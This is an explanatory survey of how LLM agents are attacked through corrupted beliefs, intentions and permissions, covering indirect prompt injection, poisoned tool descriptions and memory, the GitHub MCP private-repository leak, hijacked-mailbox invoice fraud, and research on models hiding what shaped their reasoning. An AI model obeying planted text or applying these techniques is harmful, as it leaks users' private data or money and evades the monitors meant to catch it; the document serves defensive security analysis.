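# Multi-stage attacks on LLM agents through corrupted beliefs, intentions and permissions

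## How an LLM agent reads, plans and acts

An LLM agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works in a loop: it reads information, chooses an action, carries it out through other software and reads the result. People use agents to write code, answer email and make purchases. The access that makes an agent useful also lets it harm its user if someone else can influence what it reads. Such attacks often have several steps. Hostile text misleads the agent about the facts or its task, the agent plans a harmful action as a result, and its existing access lets it carry out that action. Understanding these steps requires knowing how the loop works, why a language model has trouble telling instructions from other text, and what security engineers mean by least privilege and a confused deputy.

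### Once round the loop

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide for developers from Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop." A tool is a function, such as searching the web, opening a file or sending a message. The model produces only text, so it uses a tool by writing a request, which the surrounding software then carries out.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The software first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt contains the model's standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user, any instructions the user has saved, the current working folder and, last, the user's request. The model then either answers the user or requests a tool call. For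 a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and has the model read the whole prompt again. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user, and it may take hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). On the first pass, the prompt contains the request and a list of tools, and the model calls a tool to fetch the messages. On the second pass, the prompt also contains the messages, word for word, and the model writes the summary or calls a tool to fetch an attachment. The agent's only information about the inbox is text that somebody sent there.

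Developers call everything the model reads on one pass its context. Besides instructions and tool results, the context often holds retrieved text. In the usual method, described in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a retriever converts the query into a list of numbers, finds the passages in an indexed collection whose numbers are closest, and appends those passages to the context. The plan is also text. Codex has a built-in tool for updating its task plan, and the software feeds the model's earlier reasoning back in with each tool result, so the model's conclusions from one pass become part of what it reads on the next.

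Text can stay in the context for a long time. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence from the second tool call is still there at the fiftieth. When a session nears the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, the software replaces the history with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this by asking the model for a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. Such a summary can easily keep a claim but lose its source.

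### Tools and the Model Context Protocol

Most agents now get at least some of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced this common standard in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year.

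In the Model Context Protocol, the host is the application the user runs, the client is a connector inside it, and a server is an outside service that offers tools or data. The client first requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a formal list of the inputs the tool expects. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool, which has a one-line description about getting the current weather for a place and takes one input, a city name or zip code. If the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks the tool, fills in the city, and gets back a line of text with the temperature and cloud cover. The specification calls this "model-controlled" because the model decides which tool suits the situation.

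It makes that decision by reading the tool description, which the server's operator wrote. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, treats this reliance on natural-language descriptions as an opening for attackers. A server can also change its list of tools during a session. Servers may label tools as, say, read-only or destructive, but a blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The specification requires clients to distrust such labels unless they trust the server.

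Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. The protocol's architecture leaves security boundaries to the host process. In practice, coverage is uneven. The Codex sandbox, which limits file and network access, covers only the command-line tool that OpenAI supplies, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Risk also depends on which tools are used together. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone but much riskier in a session where another tool can send data to strangers, and users routinely combine tools from several servers.

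### Memory that outlasts the session

An agent loses its context when a session ends. To carry anything over, it needs persistent memory, meaning notes that it writes to storage outside the context window and reads back later. Anthropic gives the example of Claude playing a Pokémon game over thousands of steps. Claude kept tallies of its training progress and mapped the places it had explored, and after each context reset it read its notes and continued playing.

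The same mechanism lets bad information persist. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists memory among the places where an attacker can reach an agent, along with the web pages it visits and the tools it calls. The paper also notes that users may be unable to see what the memory contains. MultiOn, a web agent examined in the study, could keep a user's card details long after the purchase that needed them. A planted falsehood can persist in the same way, and if the agent retrieves it later, it appears as one of the agent's own notes.

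### One channel for instructions and data

Older software had a version of this problem and largely solved it. For years, attackers could type commands into a website's name field and have its database run them, because the website inserted the name into the command it sent to the database. The fix was to send the command and the name separately, so that the database can never interpret the name as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. A model converts all its input, whether the user's request or a stranger's email, into the same kind of tokens (words or fragments of words, represented as numbers) and predicts which token comes next.

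Developers try to mark the difference by tagging each piece of text with its role and ranking the roles. In Codex, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user and assistant. The model should treat text returned by a tool as information and never as instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers such labels useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

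In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found some direct evidence that a model can rely more on how a passage sounds than on its role tag to identify the passage's role. They wrapped identical copies of web text in the tags for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage carried. Because the words were the same, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in one open model. The classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user text.

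The labels and the training that goes with them still offer some protection. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary hostile commands in a web page that an agent had to summarize, the commands worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model except one, where they worked in 26%. But in a larger set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. A model has learned to separate instructions from data most of the time, but nothing in its construction enforces that separation.

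Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker either types hostile text to the model directly (direct prompt injection) or places it in material the agent will read (indirect prompt injection). *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) lists documents, search results and tool responses as carriers for the indirect form. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does, though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect form in 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, and *LLM agents security duality* cites them for the point that when a model has tools, a manipulated prompt can cause wrong actions and not just wrong text.

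Indirect prompt injection is a bigger worry for agents than the direct form because the user is honest and becomes the victim. The planted text doesn't have to be an instruction; it can be a false account number on an invoice.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If hostile text will sometimes get through, it matters what the agent can do next. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the classic design principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, so that an accident or error does limited damage. An agent that summarizes invoices, for example, needs to read mail but not to send it or move money.

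That advice assumes that somebody has authorized whatever the system permits, but with an agent, permission and authorization can differ. The software may permit the agent to send any email to anyone, while the user has authorized only one reply to one supplier. The assumption follows from Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, in which to authorize someone is to grant them access, and a permission is a particular form of access, such as reading or writing.

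*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can happen in that gap. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) that kept usage statistics in a system directory. Engineers had given the compiler a license to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

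Every component had worked as designed. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own license and the rights of whoever ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using. The engineers first added a way for programs to switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. Under that scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user didn't have.

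An agent fits the description closely because it holds real credentials and takes direction from text that anyone may have written. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the result: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In the invoice case, one of the messages contains a hostile instruction to trigger a side effect, such as a payment. The agent sends the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the restriction that the job was only to read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is calling, as the operating system at Tymshare could, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

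*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, only for cases where the agent can access something its user can't. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with access to the personnel database complies. This definition would exclude the invoice case if the user had the right to make payments. The broader definition, in which someone tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on their behalf, is closer to Hardy's and covers both cases.

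The parallel with the compiler has limits that affect the remedy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, that its authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services, and that the hostile request arrives buried in content instead of as an explicit command. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the classic deputy is confused about whom it is serving, whereas the agent is confused about what the person it serves wanted. Hardy's tokens would have protected the billing file, but they help less when the user has good reason to give the agent a token for the company's bank account and a planted sentence changes what the agent does with it. David C concludes that language models are "inherently confusable" and that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

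The invoice attack had to get through four stages: belief, intention, permission and action. First, the agent came to believe that the payment was part of its job. For security purposes, a belief is anything the agent treats as true when it plans, whatever one thinks about machine minds. The agent then formed an intention, which is a plan not yet carried out, to have the payment made. It had permission because its credential was valid for payments, although nobody had authorized this one. The final stage was the action, which moved the money out of the account.

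## The belief, intention and permission model of an attack

The four stages of the invoice attack come from *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025). An SoK, or systematization of knowledge, is a survey meant to organize a scattered field. Shi and colleagues argue that attacks as different as hostile emails and hostile tool descriptions share one cause: an agent's permissions stay fixed while the reliability of its information changes with everything it reads. They write the stages in formal notation. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, they use it to state a rule for breaking the chain and prove a theorem about that rule. In the second version, they replace the rule with a ratio of trust to risk and add a proof about the limits of fixed permissions.

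Shi and colleagues offer their framework only as a way to organize existing work, and they are inconsistent about how many papers they surveyed. The first version's appendix reports 279 retrieved records, 211 after duplicates were removed, and a final count of 104 papers in one place and 102 in another. The reference list also has 104 entries, some of which are home pages for products such as Zapier. The second version gives the number of papers as more than 200 in its abstract, 87 in its introduction and 81 in its account of methods. These discrepancies don't affect the definitions or the proof, but they weaken claims about the literature as a whole, such as the second version's finding that defences cluster at the belief and intention stages, with little work on permission.

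### A leak from a private repository

The paper's worked example is a May 2025 demonstration involving GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in projects called repositories. A repository can be public or private, and anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report, on a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes what can happen when someone with both public and private repositories connects an agent to their account through GitHub's MCP server.

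The researchers set up a public repository with a simple Pacman game and planted a hostile issue in it. They also set up several private repositories with personal projects. Acting as the owner, they asked the agent, Claude 4 Opus running in Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories and put it into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. Anyone could then read the owner's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects.

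The researchers owned all the repositories and no outsider lost anything, though Shi and colleagues call this an incident. The test is still realistic because it needed no broken component. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code, and every tool was genuine. The desktop app asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The pattern appeared again in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the security firm Noma showed that a public issue could lead an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature to copy a private file into a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) adds that Noma used its own repositories and a workflow with overly broad permissions.

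### The definitions

Shi and colleagues treat an agent's run as a sequence of events. In each event, the agent receives a message, makes a plan, obtains permission, executes an action, or writes to a log.

The notation B(φ | λ) means that the agent holds the statement φ as a belief and that φ carries the label λ. The label has four fields: the source of the information, the character of the content, its age, and the path it took to reach the agent. For the planted issue, the source field names a tool result from GitHub Issues and the content field reads "instructional." The label doesn't record whether φ is true. The software that connects the agent to its tools attaches the label as the text arrives, so the scheme doesn't rely on the language model to identify who wrote a passage. Ye and colleagues showed that language models are easily confused about this.

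An intention has four parts, written ξ = ⟨α, args, tgt, just⟩, where α is the action, args are its inputs, tgt is its target and just is a justification. In the GitHub case, the action posts a comment, the input is the text of a private file and the target is a public issue. The justification includes a machine-readable list of every belief the plan used, with each belief's label. Almost everything that follows depends on this list, but an ordinary tool call contains only a tool's name and inputs, so a developer who wanted to apply the framework would have to add it.

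Perm(α) is true if the surrounding software would let the agent perform α. In most current systems, this depends only on who the agent is and what the action is, not on what the agent has read. Shi and colleagues call this belief-blind authorization. The GitHub agent was permitted to read private repositories and post in public, so a belief-blind check allowed the leak.

With these pieces, a chained failure is four statements that become true in order. Square brackets mean "after this event."

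1. [recv(p)] B(φ | λ). After receiving the hostile message p, the agent believes φ, and the label λ marks φ as low in trust.
2. I(ξ). The agent forms an intention to do something dangerous, and the justification lists φ among its reasons.
3. I(ξ) ∧ Perm(α). The agent intends the action and the system permits it.
4. [α] Failure. After the action, the harm has happened.

Making any one of the four statements false prevents the failure. The definition excludes an agent that publishes the same private file through an honest misunderstanding, since nobody sent a hostile message. It also excludes an attack through a source that the system trusts, because the first statement requires a low-trust label, and this exclusion causes problems later.

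### Trust, risk and the rule

The framework sorts every belief into high or low trust with a function, Trust(φ, λ) = F(τ_epi(φ), τ_prov(λ)). τ_epi measures how strong the evidence for the statement is, and τ_prov measures how much assurance there is about the source. Shi and colleagues choose a simple F, which gives high trust if the evidence reaches a threshold θ and the source is "attested" or "verified," and low trust otherwise.

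Because F requires both conditions, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. A detailed and convincing bug report from an unknown account gets low trust, and so does a thinly supported claim from a verified colleague. With a weighted average, a persuasive enough stranger could outscore a vague colleague, and persuasive text is easy to produce.

F must also be monotone, meaning that better evidence or a better source can never lower trust. Without this condition, a system might trust a message with no recorded source more than one from a source known to be doubtful, and an attacker would gain by hiding a message's source.

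Actions get a similar two-way sorting, written ρ(α), by how serious their consequences are. The examples of high risk are posting to the outside world, sending data over an external network and destroying files. Trust and risk together make a two-by-two matrix:

| | Low-risk action | High-risk action |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one low-trust belief** | Ordinary permissions apply | Deny |
| **Only high-trust beliefs** | Ordinary permissions apply | Ask a human or require further proof |

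Shi and colleagues call the top right cell the failure quadrant. The top left cell makes the scheme usable, because an agent can read a stranger's bug report and summarize it for the user without triggering an alarm. A problem arises only when the report leads the agent to do something consequential.

The safety property, which corresponds to the top right cell, is that no run may contain a high-risk action if the most recent plan before it cites a low-trust belief. Under the three rules that enforce this property, the software denies a high-risk action if it rests on a low-trust belief, denies it if its justification is missing or can't be checked, and sends it to a human if it rests entirely on high-trust beliefs. This is a form of belief-aware authorization, in which permission depends partly on where the agent's beliefs came from.

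Here is the GitHub case as Shi and colleagues reconstruct it, without the check and with it.

| Step | Event | Belief-blind authorization | Belief-aware authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The agent reads the planted issue | The belief forms | The belief forms |
| Intention | The agent plans to post a private file in public | The plan forms | The plan forms |
| Permission | The software tests the plan | Allowed, since the agent may read the file and may post | Denied, since posting is high-risk and the plan cites the issue |
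| Action | The comment goes out | The file leaks | The action never runs |

The attack fools the language model in both cases. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a study of groups of agents that pass claims to one another, also uses a check that sits outside the language model and does not rely on the model to avoid proposing forbidden actions. This design is attractive because developers can write and test a small program that compares labels.

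In the reconstruction's trace, the permission step ends in either denial or human approval, but the rule for this cell permits only denial. If a human can approve the action, the safety property no longer holds as stated.

Shi and colleagues' reconstruction also differs from the actual run in what the agent did. Their agent leaks the data in a comment, while Invariant Labs' agent leaked it in a pull request. That hardly matters, as both are public posts. But the reconstruction also treats reading the private file and posting its contents as a single plan. In the actual run, the agent pulled the private data into its context first and published it afterwards. The paper's examples of high-risk actions don't include reading a file, so the check would probably have allowed the first step. It would then have had to catch the second, a plan to publish text from the owner's own private repository.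 That text may well carry a trusted label. The check works only if the plan also cites the stranger's issue as a reason for publishing it.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem rules out forbidden runs if four conditions hold. Software must label all information as it comes in, every plan must list the beliefs it used, F must be monotone, and every high-risk action must satisfy the three rules before it runs.

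The proof is only a sketch and has three steps:

1. Because of the labelling and the listing, a plan comes before every executed action, and its list covers all the beliefs that went into it. The list may be too long but never too short.
2. If any belief on the list has low trust, the check returns a denial. The event "permit" then never occurs, and without it the action can't run.
3. Nobody can get around this by degrading the information. Monotonicity means that weaker evidence or a vaguer source never raises trust, and the check treats anything omitted as low in trust.

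The argument is valid, but the second step nearly restates the rule, because a gate that refuses every high-risk plan with a low-trust citation will never let one through. The safety property covers only the beliefs that a plan *cites*, while a user wants protection against the beliefs that *shaped* the plan, cited or not. The first step assumes a link between the two.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits. They say the theorem covers what an agent executes but doesn't guarantee that the agent forms correct beliefs. They also concede that if a developer makes justifications optional or chooses a non-monotone F, the protection is reduced to ordinary least privilege. An auditor should be able to see such a choice in the logs, which record the cited beliefs, their trust scores, the decision and the reason for it.

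The safety property has a further weakness because it covers only the "most recent plan." Suppose an agent reads a hostile issue on Monday and saves a note about it, then makes a plan on Tuesday that cites the note. If the note inherited the issue's low-trust label, the check still works, and the label's path field has room for that history. If the software instead labels the note as the agent's own memory and trusts it accordingly, the check passes a plan that a stranger effectively wrote. Treating omissions as low in trust doesn't help, because the label is present but wrong. A summary made during compaction raises the same problem within a single session. The second version of the paper lists tracking information through a neural network as an open research problem, which suggests that this part remains unsolved.

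### Whether an agent can list its own reasons

The assumption that a plan lists every belief it is based on concerns how language models behave, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it. The closest experiments study chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines written reasoning as complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. Someone who knows the reasoning should then be unable to predict the answer any better by also reading the prompt. The theorem requires justifications to be complete in the same sense: given the listed beliefs, the rest of the context should not help an observer predict which action the agent will choose. The paper's standard example of a failure is a hint in the prompt that changes the answer but never appears in the reasoning.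 The same failure occurs in an agent when a planted issue changes a tool call without appearing in the justification, and the plan then passes the check when it shouldn't.

Such omissions are common, at least in tests built to provoke them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) took 498 questions from two standard exam-style tests, added six kinds of misleading hint and gave them to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. It examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Each model produced a long private train of thought and a shorter answer for the user, and the two diverged in 55.4% of these cases. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A justification resembles the answer more than the private reasoning, since the model writes it for something else to read.

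This does not directly test the theorem's assumption, because the models were answering exam questions and were not asked to list their sources in a fixed format, which might well lead them to disclose more. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a more encouraging comparison, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though it used only one kind of hint. The paper also describes work showing that a model can seem faithful and still leave out key factors. How often this happens varies sharply between model families. Such omissions are a problem for a security guarantee, because the proof does not allow any.

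The fallback for omissions does not fix this. Software can detect that a justification is missing or refers to a nonexistent belief, but it cannot tell from the list alone that a belief was left out. The language model that writes the list has already read the hostile text, so the attacker has had a chance to influence it.

The software, instead of the language model, could list everything in the context. This would satisfy the first step of the proof without requiring the model to have self-knowledge, provided that the labels are right. But an agent such as Codex keeps all its earlier tool results in the prompt, so after reading a single public issue, it would be unable to take any high-risk action for the rest of the session, even one unrelated to the issue. The list therefore has to be short enough to keep the agent useful but long enough to be safe, and the theorem doesn't show how to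 find such a list.

Even a perfect list would block some legitimate work. For example, someone who maintains a popular project may want an agent to reply to bug reports. Each reply is a public post based on a stranger's text, which the first rule forbids.

GitHub has faced a similar conflict with a defence that acts earlier in the chain. In December 2025, it announced a lockdown mode for its MCP server, which hides public content from the agent unless the content's author has the right to change the repository's code (GitHub, 2025). Some jobs require the agent to read this untrusted content, including sorting incoming issues, planning work from them and detecting spam. GitHub's documentation says developers may want to turn lockdown mode off for these jobs, and describes doing so as safe for workflows that have other suitable controls.

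### Three paths into the chain

Shi and colleagues distinguish three ways corrupted information can enter: through the results that tools and other agents return, through tool descriptions, and through direct instructions. The check handles some of these much better than others.

**Tool and agent results.** The GitHub case is an example of this path, which suits the framework best because the software knows which tool returned which text. The second version of the paper cites attacks that format hostile text to look like part of the conversation. That may fool the language model, but it doesn't change a label that the software has already attached. Results from other agents are harder to label usefully. The receiving system can tell which agent sent a message, but that agent may have picked up hostile text itself, and the second version cites research in which malicious instructions spread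 covertly from one agent to the next. A label that names only the last sender wouldn't show where those instructions came from.

Invariant Labs contrasts attacks through tool descriptions with its own demonstration, in which all the tools could be fully trusted. Attackers can use a description to steer an agent toward a tool or to give it instructions. According to the second version, some attacks take effect while the agent is still connecting to the server, before it has called any tool. That version also cites a measurement of more than 34,000 third-party tool endpoints in a single MCP store, far too many to review by hand.

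Any plan to use a tool relies on the tool's description. Under a strict reading of the framework, the software must therefore deny every high-risk action through a tool whose description comes from an unverified source, however harmless the tool is. That may be the right policy for payments, but it would rule out a good deal of what people now do with MCP. The paper's integration notes for MCP are more lenient, perhaps by accident. Developers following them would label everything that tools return, but the notes don't mention descriptions, so a developer who followed only the notes would leave descriptions unlabeled.

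**Direct instructions** are the user's request and the developer's standing instructions. Shi and colleagues give them the highest trust, and they keep that label even when someone has corrupted them. A user might copy text from a web page into a request without reading it closely. Because the user is authenticated, the software labels the whole request as highest-trust. The first condition in the definition of a chained failure is then false, the rule against low-trust beliefs never applies, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens next.

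### False content with a trusted label

F needs some assurance about the source, which in practice means knowing who sent a message. This doesn't guarantee that the message is true, because a reliable sender can be wrong and an attacker can take over a reliable sender's account. A corrupted instruction is one example of this gap. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* makes the general point that a message can carry valid proof for its authorization check without being true.

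GitHub now runs a system of this kind, so the gap is not just theoretical. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that gives each issue, comment or code change one of five integrity levels. The highest level is for changes that a maintainer has merged into the project. The other levels, in descending order, are for content from owners, members and collaborators, which the system labels "approved"; content from outside contributors; content from people with no history in the project; and content from blocked users, which an agent never sees. A developer sets the minimum level for each agent. Unlike the check in the framework of Shi and colleagues, this filter removes text before the agent reads it, but its labels serve a similar purpose.

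GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and fills a repository with malicious comments, the filter will label them all "approved." The feature also doesn't yet stop an agent from moving data from one repository to another, although the system tracks where private data came from. GitHub Next relies on other layers, such as a network firewall and limits on what the agent can publish, to contain the damage.

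GitHub's documentation describes several ways for content to get a good label. Merged code gets the top level no matter who wrote it, even if the reviewer missed something. Everything in a private repository counts as approved. If a developer turns the option on, a maintainer can also promote a stranger's issue to "approved" with a thumbs-up. Most people who give a useful bug report a thumbs-up are thanking the author and have not checked the text for hidden instructions. Under F, all of these would probably count as assurance about the source, and only the evidence score could keep a false statement from getting high trust.

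The framework adds no check when a highly trusted false belief leads to a low-risk action. If the action is high-risk, the remaining safeguard is the third rule, which sends the decision to a person or demands further proof. Further proof of who sent the message does not help if the sender's account is compromised, so the decision falls to the person. How well they decide depends on what they see and how often they are asked, and many of the users Invariant Labs describes had already opted out of being asked.

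Suppose that in the invoice case an attacker takes over a real supplier's mailbox and sends a bill with a new account number. The email comes from a verified address, the amount is what the user expected, and every belief behind the payment carries a high-trust label. The software follows the third rule and asks the user to approve the payment. Unless the user notices that the account number has changed and phones the supplier, the money goes to the attacker.

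## What it means for an agent's belief to be corrupted

Suppose a company has an accounts assistant, an agent that reads the company's email, keeps notes on suppliers and pays invoices. On Tuesday it reads an email from a supplier's hijacked mailbox saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The email contains no command. On Friday a manager asks the assistant to pay the supplier, and it sends the money to a thief. The assistant did its assigned task with the right tool and paid the right amount, but it had a false belief about the supplier's account number.

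Fraudsters have sent this email to human bookkeepers for years. A bookkeeper who falls for it clearly has a false belief, but it is less clear what state the assistant is in when it does the same.

### Three senses of belief

An agent's "belief" can refer to three different things.

One sense of belief is text in the agent's context. Once the assistant has read the email, its prompt contains the statement that the supplier has changed banks. Software can inspect and label that text, which is why Shi and colleagues attach their trust labels there. But this sense is too broad to define corruption, because the same words are in the context even when the assistant recognizes a common fraud and warns the manager.

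A belief can also be a state inside the model, a pattern in the numbers it computes as it reads. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) links this sense of belief to representationalist theories in philosophy, which focus on the internal representations that make up beliefs. Dispositionalist theories instead define beliefs by how they correspond to behaviour.

In the behavioural sense, a belief is whatever best explains the agent's choices. Suppose the assistant enters the new number in the payment form, gives it to a colleague who asks, and queries an invoice that shows the old one. We would expect all three actions if it believed the account had changed. Philosophers call this approach interpretationism, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions imply that a thermometer has beliefs. That may be a serious problem for a theory of mind, but it hardly matters for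 security, because an attacker can turn off the heating by warming a thermostat's sensor whether or not the thermostat believes anything.

Security work needs the behavioural sense of belief to define corruption, because the harm comes from what the agent does. Researchers can test for corruption in this sense by running the same task with and without the email and checking whether the money goes to a different account. Defences still have to work largely on text, since a program can label an email but not a disposition. A reliable way to read beliefs from inside the model would help defences target dispositions more directly.

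### Whether beliefs guide what models do

The behavioural sense is only useful if a model's choices are consistent enough for a belief to explain them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on three kinds of problem: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They used 500 cases of each kind and gave the model 16 different prompts per case, some asking for a probability and others asking for a decision or offering a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 answers to each case with a single number, the model's inferred degree of belief.

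For the most capable models, a belief inferred from a model's probability answers predicted its decisions, and a belief inferred from its decisions predicted its probability answers. Scores were about 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Weaker models scored much lower. If that trend holds, corrupting a belief becomes more useful to an attacker as models improve, because one changed belief in a consistent model affects every decision that depends on it. However, the problems were simple. Each had one unknown with two possible values, and Werewolf was the only one where some of the text came from a player with a reason to deceive.

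A model's stated beliefs are a fair but incomplete guide to its actual beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions helped predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probabilities, so the models were acting on information that their stated beliefs left out. The discrepancy was small in the strongest models. Wilder worked on both papers, so they are not fully independent.

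*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal states instead. The researchers asked factual questions, sometimes adding a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. As the model reasoned, they copied its internal states into a separate run of the same model, had that run describe them, and counted how often each city's name appeared. Their score is the rate for the true answer minus the rate for the false one, so a positive score means Paris appeared more often than New York.

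In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the median score was 0.45 for the question alone, 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer in a neutral sentence, and −0.35 when the prompt asserted it. Attributing the claim to an encyclopedia gave −0.40, and attributing it to an anonymous Reddit post gave −0.22. Naming a doubtful source therefore weakened the false answer, but not enough to restore the true one. The score for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B moved in the same directions but stayed positive throughout.

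Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether these states affect the answer by amplifying the state for whichever answer the model had not chosen. The odds moved toward that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% expected by chance. This supports a causal role, although moving the odds is a weaker result than changing the answer. They also define belief loosely, counting any concept that guides the response, whether or not the model holds anything to be true.

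In other experiments, a model had the right information but failed to use it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, on a task where it had to move around a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The researchers also decoded the model's beliefs from its internal states and measured how much value it lost by not taking the best action given those beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, so reasoning brought its actions closer to its beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs had become less precise.

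When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning text from one decision into another, the model's action followed the transplanted text. Editing the model's internal states had much less effect. That weaker effect seems to conflict with the results from Gemma and Llama, but the tasks and methods of intervention differ too much to say which result is more typical.

The meaning of an internal measurement can also change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that separates factual answers from non-factual ones, then replays role-play conversations to the model. The signal stayed roughly stable for general questions but flipped for questions about the subject of the conversation, so that factual answers registered as non-factual. A monitor calibrated before such a conversation would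 give wrong readings on the subject being manipulated.

Ye and colleagues call prompt injection "state poisoning" because their classifier could predict whether an attack would succeed before the model generated any text. However, the classifier measured who the model thought had written a passage, and a model can be right about that and still believe a false account number. The evidence supports talking about beliefs in the behavioural sense, at least for strong models making well-defined decisions, but it doesn't yet justify relying on a readout of the model's internal state to protect payments.

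### Commands, false facts and misleading truths

A thief who wants the supplier's money could send the accounts assistant a command to pay a particular account. If the assistant obeys, it makes a mistake about authority, because it treats a stranger's order as part of its job. The email about the change of bank instead gives the assistant false information, which it uses in a job the manager really did give it.

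The thief might not need to lie. Suppose one message accurately says that the supplier is changing banks, and another accurately gives the account number of a different company with almost the same name. The assistant wrongly infers from these messages that the account belongs to the supplier.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies prompt injections into those that change which actions the agent takes and those that change only details, such as the recipient or the amount. An invoice that tells the agent to pay it is in the first group. The email about the change of bank is outside the classification, which covers injected instructions, because it doesn't contain one. But it has the same effect as an injection in the second group. The assistant looks up the supplier and makes a payment, as it does every month, so a monitor watching for unusual tool calls would not flag the payment.

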